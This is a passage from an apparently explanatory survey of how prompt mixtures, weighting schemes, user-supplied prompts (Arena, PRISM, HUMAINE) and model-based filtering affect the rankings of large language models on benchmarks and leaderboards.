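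The researchers first tested whether the models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts. They shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which kept its average score but broke any link with the other models' results. On all four benchmarks, the models' real results matched each other more closely than the shuffled results did. Prompts that are harder for every model would produce this pattern without changing the models' order, so the pattern alone doesn't show that any ranking was wrong.

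They then changed the weights. Some schemes grouped prompts with similar results and kept only the most typical prompt from each group, or gave more weight to the atypical ones. Models moved by up to five places in the rankings. They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights, which changed scores by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws, while there were practically no reversals on CNN/Daily Mail.

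The random weights are more informative about sampling error than about different uses. Drawing weights this way is mathematically the same as the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method of estimating sampling error. With about 1,200 questions, sampling error alone would produce a range of roughly this size, and the two models that swapped places in half of the draws were practically tied. The test therefore shows how reliably a benchmark of that length can separate two models. A user with an unusual mixture of prompts could see larger changes, because their weights would favour whole groups of related prompts.

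The study also examined why some prompts produced similar results. Similarity in meaning explained it only for CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, people's written explanations of why a model had failed helped account for it, but the prompts' own text didn't. Several of these explanations said that the model could not do arithmetic. Deleting prompts that look alike would therefore miss some of the redundancy, since two prompts about different things can test the same weakness.

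### How an average can steer development

If developers try to climb a leaderboard, its mix of prompts may affect what they build as well as how their models rank. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, because nobody can rerun the history of model development with a different leaderboard.

In the simulation, each model has a strength in each of several independent skills. Each prompt gives every skill a weight, and the weights add up to one. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences between their strengths. The simulation starts with randomly generated prompts and models. Each round, it generates random improvements and adds a new model that ranks first in the ratings. One version keeps the same prompts throughout, while the other also adds a prompt each round, choosing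 the one with the highest separability from 64 random candidates. Separability measures how strongly a prompt distinguishes the existing models.

Liu and colleagues ran 32 trials and measured how evenly the models' strengths were spread over the skills. Under Elo ratings, a chess system closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, the models became steadily more specialised. This happened because a model's rating rises most when it improves at the skill the prompts weight most heavily. If the average prompt gives one skill a weight of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, an improvement in the first skill raises the rating by a third more than the same improvement in either of the others. A small chance imbalance in the initial prompts is enough to determine which skill the models specialise in.

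Adding prompts made the specialisation worse. The most separating prompts test the skill in which the models differ most, and this tends to be the one that some of them have just improved. More prompts about that skill then increase the reward for improving it further. (A later section covers the use of separability to pick prompts for real benchmarks.)

The simulation shows that this feedback can happen, but not how strong it is in practice. Real skills overlap, so work on coding may also improve mathematics, and developers have aims other than ranking high on a leaderboard.

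### Ratings that ignore copies

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the average with weights from a game between three imaginary players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers to the prompt. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on how clearly its model wins or loses. The rebel gets the opposite score, except that it always gets −1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores well when either model wins clearly, so it favours prompts that separate the models.

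The players may choose at random with any probabilities. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The prompt player's equilibrium probabilities are used as the prompts' weights. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it. The best models have a rating of zero, and the others have negative ratings.

A game like this can have many equilibria, which would give different ratings. The researchers found 80 in which every player makes a single fixed choice, and computed another 128 in which players choose at random. A common way to choose one equilibrium is to start from probabilities that are as even as possible, but copies of a prompt distort this starting point. With two different prompts, each begins with a probability of one half. If someone adds eight copies of the second, it and its copies begin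 with a combined probability of nine tenths. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of evenness that counts a prompt and all its copies as one option.

The resulting ratings are clone-invariant, which means that adding an exact copy of a prompt or model doesn't change any rating. To test this, the researchers ranked 17 models on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Before they added any copies, the new rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models a place or two higher or lower. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. It had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies, but was still first under the equilibrium ratings after 500.

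They also tried up to 1,000 near-copies, for which the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo ranking became more and more distorted. But the researchers made these near-copies by adding random noise of at most 0.01 to the recorded scores, which run from −1 to 1, rather than by rewording prompts. Rewording a real prompt could easily change a verdict by more than that, so the test is weak evidence of how the equilibrium rankings would hold up against an attacker who writes many different questions about the same weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the model under attack, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured itself.

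The method has two practical drawbacks. It needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt. This test took about 544,000 judgments, since the judge compared each pair eight times. A small share of the prompts also heavily influences the ratings. If 20 prompts carried all the weight equally, a win rate near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, however many other prompts were in the set.

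### Deviation ratings and maximal lotteries

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of choosing between equilibria. Its method looks for the most stable outcome, the one in which players would lose most by changing their choices, and uses those losses as the ratings. Several equilibria may meet this condition, but they all give the same ratings. The ratings always exist and are clone-invariant, and a model that does at least as well as another in every situation never has a lower rating.

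On the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark, this method produced a tie for first place between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tied because no model was best at everything. Each had its own strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Someone who has to pick one of the four still needs to decide which tasks matter.

A maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory, is a set of probabilities for picking a model at random that gives an expected win rate of at least 50% against each individual model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method works even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single ranking can represent. Adding a copy of a model only splits that model's probability, but adding copies of a prompt can still change the result, because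 the method starts from win rates averaged over all the prompts.

The maximal lottery can be very sensitive to the mixture of prompts. In an example by Khalaf and colleagues, model 1 beats both its rivals on English prompts, while on Spanish prompts each model beats one rival and loses to the other. All the wins are by the same margin. The lottery always picks model 1 if 51% of the prompts are in English, but picks models 1 and 3 about equally often if 49% are.

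Khalaf and colleagues' alternative, the robust lottery, maximises the win rate under the least favourable mixture of user groups within a range that the evaluator sets. It is a version of the third target, with user groups in place of harmful prompts. On Arena data split by language, the ordinary maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it between that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones.

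### Whether equilibrium weights describe any real use

One objection to the equilibrium methods is that their weights don't describe how people use models. An imaginary player chose the weights to separate the models, so a high rating doesn't mean that typical users will be satisfied. The weights can also change when a new model enters the comparison, even if users' needs haven't. And if many people ask the same question, that may be good evidence that it is important. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated prompts goes against the spirit of voting theory, in which a thousand identical votes count a thousand times.

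They reply that an open leaderboard is not much like an election, because anyone can submit any prompt any number of times. The number of copies of a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how many people need it answered. Marris and colleagues add that the people who submit prompts to Arena may not represent the people who use language models. On this view, the plain average doesn't describe real use either, and it is easier to manipulate.

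The reply is convincing for a public website whose prompts come from unknown people with unknown motives. It is much weaker for an organisation with reliable records of its own users' prompts, because the organisation then knows roughly what the weights should be, and equilibrium weights would ignore that knowledge. It could still use a clone-invariant rating as a check, since a model that leads only under the plain average may be ahead because one topic has many similar prompts.

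### Leaderboards for a chosen set of prompts

Another response is to give up on a single ranking and let each user see how models rank on their own kinds of prompts. The simplest way is a separate leaderboard for each topic, but this needs a lot of data. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a database query language, which accounts for only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect up to about a million votes in total.

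Frick and colleagues trained a language model to predict a leaderboard from the text of a prompt. It estimates each compared model's strength on that prompt, which replaces the model's single fixed strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. They trained several versions on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. Given a collection of prompts, such as a company's chat history, the system predicts the win rates on each prompt and fits one ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to all of them. Users can supply any mixture of prompts without collecting new votes.

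In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for the system to get close to the ranking based on actual votes. The system also predicted individual votes with much less error than the overall leaderboard did. The difference was several times as large as the difference between the leaderboard and guessing.

Frick and colleagues then used the predictions to send each new prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025, the best version of this router scored 1,389 on Arena, 25 points ahead of the strongest single model it could choose (1,364). That lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. When each system was scored on its own weakest category, the router led by 51 points, or a win rate of about 57%. The router could beat the strongest model only by sending some prompts to other models that answered them better, so its lead is direct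 evidence that the models' relative strengths depended on the prompt. The gain was fairly small, which suggests that the best model overall was also a good choice for most prompts.

The predictions also reflect the preferences of Arena's voters. A hospital could enter its own prompts, but the result would estimate which answers those voters would prefer, and doctors might prefer different ones.

Jung and colleagues let users set the weights directly. They used language models and manual checks to sort the Arena prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped into 53 categories, and compared the ranking in each category with the overall one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.93 for applied engineering but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.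 MiniMax-M1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics. Some of these differences must be noise, because each category has far fewer prompts than the full data set.

Their interface shows the categories next to a ranking of the models. Users choose the categories they need, give more weight to some of them, read example prompts and watch the ranking change. In a study with ten people experienced in developing or evaluating AI, several looked through the narrow topics within a category and removed the ones that didn't fit their needs. Others read example prompts to see why a model had done well. One participant, who was choosing a model for maths teaching, left out questions too advanced for the intended students. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate in one category because it was based on too few votes.

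A study this small can show how people use such a tool, but not whether they end up with better models. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. Users who can see the ranking while adjusting the weights can also keep adjusting them until their favourite model comes first. A ranking with custom weights is therefore more credible if the evaluator chose and recorded the weights before seeing the results.

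## Comparisons in which users bring their own prompts

When users supply the prompts, a comparison's weights depend on who visits the website, what they ask, how they follow up on the answers and whether they vote, so nobody sets the weights in advance. The best-known comparison of this kind began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. By March 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran it at the time, had used it to evaluate more than 90 models (LMSYS, 2024).

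### How Arena works

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the website reveals the models' names as soon as a visitor has voted between two anonymous answers. It then picks two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Anyone can submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

Visitors choose the questions but not the models. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each public model has roughly the same chance of appearing, except that new and leading models can appear more often. Arena reweights the votes to compensate when it calculates the scores. Each prompt goes to only two models, so this isn't a crossed design. But because chance determines which models get each prompt, a visitor with unusual questions can't easily direct them at one model, and over thousands of votes, all the models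 available at the same time should get a similar mix of questions.

The French government's arena, compar:IA, lets users select which models to compare. *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 72% of the arena's decisive votes came from random pairs of models and 19% from pairs that users had selected. Users who select the models can choose questions with those models in mind.

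Random pairing balances the prompts only between models that are available at the same time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share of Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. A model withdrawn before such a change keeps a score based on the earlier mix of prompts.

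Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. Most prompts were of the first kind early on and of the second kind later. When the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed. They chose quite extreme win rates, so the simulation shows how the problem arises but not how large it is on the real website.

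### What visitors ask

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. In the more recent part of the data, 26% of the prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and 37% were classed as hard. A prompt can belong to several categories. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

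Trends in these categories can be misleading because a language model assigns the labels. The share of prompts labelled "instruction following" fell sharply in 2025, but LMArena attributes most of the fall to a new labelling model. In a test against labels from four larger models, 57% of the old model's "instruction following" labels were correct, compared with 89% of the new model's.

Arena's decisions about its website affect which prompts count towards its rankings, even though visitors write them. It also offers direct chats with a single named model. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these chats into comparisons of two randomly chosen models, and according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the resulting votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. The prompts in these comparisons are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding and instruction following. Arena also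 found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It added terms to its Bradley-Terry model to correct for both biases, but these don't adjust for the new mixture of prompts.

Small changes in the mixture of prompts matter because many models are nearly tied. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on the ranking, shows only 2 points between seventh and tenth place in the week to 22 November 2026, which means the seventh-place model is expected to beat the tenth-place model 50.3% of the time. Suppose the tenth-place model's win rate against the seventh-place model is 5 percentage points higher on coding prompts than on other prompts. Raising the share of coding prompts by about 6 percentage points would then erase the gap.

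Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. This covers sampling error, but not what would happen with a different mixture of prompts. (A later section looks at how few votes it can take to change the leader.)

### Follow-up questions and missing votes

In May 2025, LMArena launched an interface that lets visitors ask another question after they vote. Two new models then receive the earlier conversation, including the winning answer. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data followed another vote in the same session, and the longest session contained 118 votes.

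When LMArena included these later votes, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose noticeably. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model. In later rounds, then, models respond partly to text by other models, and some seem to handle that better than others. People who stay for several questions may also ask different things from people who leave after one, which could explain some of the change.

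Follow-up questions cause a different problem when an evaluator scores only the answers to them. In June 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. The leaderboard uses votes as well as signs such as file downloads and expressions of disapproval. One of its scores originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed, while a model that got things right the first time received no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge.

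Many answers never receive a vote. The compar:IA data contain 641,277 conversation turns but about 208,000 reactions. In some conversations, the user voted on one turn but not others, so the share of conversations without any vote must be lower than the share of turns without a reaction. Still, the people who vote may not be typical, since someone who gets a perfect answer might copy it and leave.

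Arena also discards the votes from converted direct chats when the visitor skips the question. If visitors skip because the answers are equally good, the remaining votes exaggerate the difference between the models. Suppose A wins 42% of comparisons, B wins 28% and the other 30% are ties. A's win rate is 57% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are dropped. Dropping ties can't reverse the order of two models compared directly, because the model with more wins is ahead either way. But if users are more likely to leave after a bad answer from one model than from another, the missing votes can change the order.

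### The case for letting users ask

The main argument for this design is that people who ask a question know what they wanted. Someone who needs a wedding speech for a shy friend can tell whether an answer would suit the occasion, while an outside judge has to guess from a short prompt. The design also prevents organisers from filling the test with questions that favour one model, on purpose or by accident.

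LMArena emphasises that each model faces constantly changing prompts and a changing group of users. Even Singh and colleagues, who criticise the website in other respects, agree that open prompts can keep up with models' abilities and reveal uses that the developers didn't foresee.

Having many people write the prompts is also a statistical advantage, as the earlier table of design effects shows. A few enthusiasts could supply a large share of a public arena's prompts, which would reduce this advantage, but this is hard to check. The public data from compar:IA, for example, don't identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test whether votes by the same person resemble each other.

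Users who know what they want may still not know whether an answer is correct. People often ask about a medicine or a law because they don't know the answer, so they may judge the responses by appearance. In the compar:IA data, answers with more bold text won more often. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. This doesn't prove that bold text sways voters, since better answers may also have a clearer layout. The gap between short and long conversations may also arise because users who continue a conversation differ from those who don't.

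### PRISM: the same people, different kinds of conversation

Researchers can test whether users' questions affect a ranking by asking the same people to hold different kinds of conversation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, do this with 21 models in late 2023. The design is still informative, though the models are long out of date.

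The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations, two of each of three types. In an "unguided" conversation, participants could talk about anything. In a "values guided" one, they were asked to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as work, religion or family. In a "controversy guided" one, they were asked to talk about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, and up to four models answered it. Participants then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

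The instructions strongly affected what people asked. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and values-guided ones about relationships, religion or job searches. Unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using a subset of 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked highly on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This may be because participants gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which controversial questions presumably provoke more often. But these and other features of the answers explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

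This is fairly good evidence that the kind of question affects the ranking, because differences between the participants can't explain the changes. But each type of conversation provides only about 400 ratings per model, and Kirk and colleagues highlight the models that moved furthest, so chance may account for part of the changes. The instructions may also have changed what people wanted from an answer. Someone who has just been told to discuss something controversial might give a higher rating to an answer that takes a side than they would have given the same answer in an unguided conversation.

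Kirk and colleagues also compared their results with data from Chatbot Arena, using the same ranking method. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. The prompts are one likely cause, since Chatbot Arena had more coding and practical tasks. But the participants and their incentives also differed, and the researchers told the models in PRISM to keep their answers to 50 words, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of prompts than the one between conversation types.

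### What the balanced subset leaves uncontrolled

The rankings in PRISM also varied with where people lived or came from. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The balanced subset rules out one explanation, that some groups held more controversial conversations than others.

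It doesn't equalise the topics within each type. For example, participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. In the researchers' invented example, if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, men will appear to dislike GPT-4 even if their tastes are the same as everyone else's.

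Part of the data suggests that tastes differ. Kirk and colleagues looked for nearly identical prompts from different people. In one group of these prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked "Does God exist?" They report that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same. Such groups cover only some of the prompts, so they can't show how much of a regional difference in a model's rank is due to taste.

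### HUMAINE: different people, freely chosen topics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a newer and larger study that varied the people instead of the type of conversation. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that carefully chosen samples matter. They recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and later weighted the results to match census data.

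Participants chose their own topic and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. Each message went to both models, so a participant couldn't ask one model an easier follow-up question than the other. But a follow-up often responds to only one of the answers. If only one model has suggested a restaurant, "Is it open on Sundays?" is a strange question to ask the other. Petrova and colleagues accepted this drawback because separate conversations could diverge too much to compare fairly.

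Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The researchers then measured how far, on average, a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank:

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons in that age group. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

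The rankings would differ somewhat by chance even if all groups had identical preferences. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model on average, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The shifts for ethnicity and politics could therefore be partly noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger shift with age, because the age groups were about the same size as the others.

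### Different questions or different tastes

The shift with age could mean that older and younger people want different things from the same answer, or that they ask about different things and the models differ in what they are good at. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using HUMAINE's published analysis.

An invented example shows why. Suppose people ask about either technology or health, and model A competes with model B:

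| | Technology's share of questions (young / old) | A's win rate on technology (young / old) | A's win rate on health (young / old) | A's overall win rate (young / old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 70% / 20% | 60% / 60% | 45% / 45% | 55.5% / 48% |
| Different tastes | 50% / 50% | 63% / 55.5% | 48% / 40.5% | 55.5% / 48% |

In both cases, A leads among younger people and trails among older ones, by the same margins. But in the first case, any two people with the same question are equally likely to prefer A. An analyst could tell the cases apart by calculating each group's win rate on each topic, then weighting the topics the same way for both groups. With equal shares of technology and health, the difference between the age groups' win rates disappears in the first case and stays at 7.5 points in the second.

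Petrova and colleagues' statistical model accounts for each AI model's general strength and the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, but not for the topic of conversation. The appendices examine combinations of characteristics, such as age and politics, but only in relation to how often people declare a tie. A language model later sorted the conversations by topic. Health was the most common (12.9%), followed by sport (8.8%) and technology (8.1%), but the paper has no ranking by topic and no breakdown of topics by age. Because the researchers released the votes and information about the conversations, someone else could probably adjust for topic.

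Even that would be only a partial solution, because a 25-year-old's health questions may be about exercise and a 70-year-old's about blood pressure. When people judge only the answers to their own prompts, it is hard to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the judge. Having each age group judge answers to the other group's prompts would separate the two better, but it would lose the main advantage of user-supplied prompts, which is that the judges know what they wanted when they asked.

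The age difference matters to a company that wants to know which model its older customers would like, whichever explanation is right, because the company only needs to know how those customers react to answers to their own questions. A developer who wants to improve a model for older users does need the explanation, because improving the model's medical knowledge takes different work from changing its tone.

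Letting users choose their own prompts also leaves some subjects largely untested. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in trust, ethics and safety. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, so most participants probably saw little that would reveal a difference in safety, and their ties are weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

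### Unequal access to users' prompts

Users' prompts can also influence the models themselves if developers train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated how much of Arena's data each developer had received by early 2025. Most of the team was from Cohere, which submits models to the website. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%.

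A developer that runs its own models receives every prompt the website sends to them, so it collects more prompts when it has more models on the site or when they appear more often. When Cohere tested three versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

In its reply, Arena objected to an estimate that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, because the estimate left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the share at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about what counts as open. The published paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not deny that large developers' models appear more often. It said that it shows the best models more frequently to improve users' experience, and that the largest developers often have several of them.

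Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because some prompts recur. In 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if close paraphrases are counted.

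Suppose 9% of a month's prompts are repeats, and a model that would otherwise win half of its comparisons wins every one that uses a repeated prompt. Its overall win rate would rise to 54.5%, a gain of about 31 points on Arena's scale. This is a rough upper limit, because a model can't win every vote and its rivals may have seen the same prompts. But even a fraction of that gain would be enough to pass several of the models near the top.

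### Does training on the prompts help?

Singh and colleagues tested the value of the data by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the mixture of training data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the website, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
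| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the source of the paper's widely quoted 112% gain, but scores on the MMLU exam did not improve. The researchers conclude that the benefit is specific to Arena-style prompts and may reflect overfitting.

Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an automatic judge, so it doesn't show a gain on the live website. That is correct, and the 112% figure does not predict Arena scores. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on Arena-Hard correlate 98.6% with Arena's own. But a correlation across models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

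The conclusion about overfitting is also less certain than it looks. Multiple-choice exams differ from open conversation in format as well as subject, so the Arena data might have improved the model's answers to open-ended questions in general. Testing the model on open-ended prompts from another source, such as a company's help desk, would have been more informative.

Arena's broader defence, quoted by The Decoder, is that it's good if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if the target population is Arena's users, but less convincing for a buyer with other needs.

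A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 raised a similar issue. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised for human preference. Arena promised to change its policies and to add the public version of the model.

The April 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints. A developer whose model is listed early on the leaderboard must confirm that it is identical to the one it will release. Scores from pre-release tests stay provisional until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publishes a list of retired models. All developers may test several unreleased versions, as capacity allows.

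Arena still shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models. At least one model in every comparison must be public, but up to 80% of comparisons can include an unreleased one. Developers with many models in progress can therefore still collect more prompts than others. Waiting for new votes removes the advantage of picking a version that scored well by luck, but developers who trained on similar prompts keep their advantage because the new votes come from the same website and much the same kinds of questions.

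## Prompts filtered, picked or written by a model

Evaluators often use a model to build a prompt set because people are slower and cost more. The model may filter out questions that are too easy, pick the ones most likely to separate the models being compared, or write all of them. If the same model or a close relative is also being compared, the prompts are biased because they depend partly on its own strengths and weaknesses. Filtering usually lowers its score, while writing the prompts usually raises it.

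A's model-by-prompt interaction, g<sub>A</sub> in the notation of the first section, averages about zero over a representative set of prompts. Its average is negative over prompts that A failed and tends to be positive over prompts that A wrote.

### How a filter separates two equal models

Suppose models A and B have the following chances of answering 1,000 questions correctly:

| Questions | A | B | Expected failures by A |
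|---|---|---|---|
| 250 easy for both | 90% | 90% | 25 |
| 250 that suit A | 90% | 50% | 25 |
| 250 that suit B | 50% | 90% | 125 |
| 250 hard for both | 50% | 50% | 125 |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 300 |

An evaluator who wants a harder test runs A once and keeps the 300 questions it fails. This makes the test harder for A but no harder for B. A scores 0% if the evaluator reuses its recorded answers. If both models answer the questions in a new run, A scores 57% and B scores 70%. A's score rises because some of its failures were bad luck, but the kept set still has five times as many questions that suit B as questions that suit A.

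Filtering with both models restores the tie. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that both A and B fail (about 90), each scores 57% on a fresh attempt. But a model C that was not used for filtering, and has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, would lead both by 13 points despite being no better overall.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of adversary matters, using four datasets and 18 language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

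Their filter was an adapted version of AFLite, an existing algorithm. It starts by training the adversary on a small part of the task's training data and recording its internal representation of every question, which is a list of numbers. It then fits many simple classifiers to random subsets of the training questions to predict the answers from these numbers alone. If enough of the classifiers get a test question right, the algorithm treats it as easy and removes it. The process repeats with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

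Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary. When a tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested models separately from the adversaries, so the drop can't be due only to testing a model on examples filtered using its own answers.

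Noise probably explains part of the reshuffling. After strong filtering on the two sentence datasets, every model scored between roughly 35% and 45%, not far above chance, so a handful of questions could move a model several places. Noise would not explain why models consistently dropped in the ranking when the adversary was a related model.

Five people had labelled each question in the sentence datasets, and the stronger the adversary used for filtering, the less they agreed about the questions that survived. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering can turn a small share of faulty questions into a large one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly but misses all the faulty ones. A filter that keeps only the questions the model misses will keep 98 sound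 questions and 20 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to 17%.

Something similar can happen when people keep writing questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong. ANLI, one of the benchmarks from the section on weighting, was made this way in three rounds. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the last two and scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had only a few such datasets, so they treated this as a sign, but not proof, that the method penalizes the target model. They advise evaluators to test a wide range of models and not to use the target model's score to measure how hard the questions are.

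### A panel of models as the filter

Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models, dropping a question if a certain number of them answer it correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can't score higher on the kept questions by being on the panel than it would if an outside model took its place. This holds for any panel and any threshold, provided the evaluator scores the same answers used for filtering.

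For example, a panel of four models might keep a question only when fewer than two of them solve it. Model A's result then matters only if exactly one of the other three solves the question. If A also solves it, the total reaches two and the panel drops the question. If A fails, the question stays. A's result can therefore affect the selection only by removing questions that A solves or keeping questions that A fails.

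Li measured the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from published results. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 percentage points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Larger panels reduce the penalty because each vote is less likely to be decisive.

Li then let the panel vote on BigCodeBench tasks with detailed instructions, but scored its members on the same tasks with shorter instructions. With eight models, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. About a third of the penalty therefore remained when the scored answers were not the ones used in the vote, which suggests that the filter had picked up some lasting weaknesses as well as one-off failures.

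Models from the same line as a panel member, such as Qwen or Mistral, also score slightly lower. Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from one line with panels that had only one. Models from that line that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on the questions kept by the panels with four. In larger panels, the penalty from a member's own vote shrank, but when several members came from the same line, the extra penalty from the other members' votes did not shrink with it.

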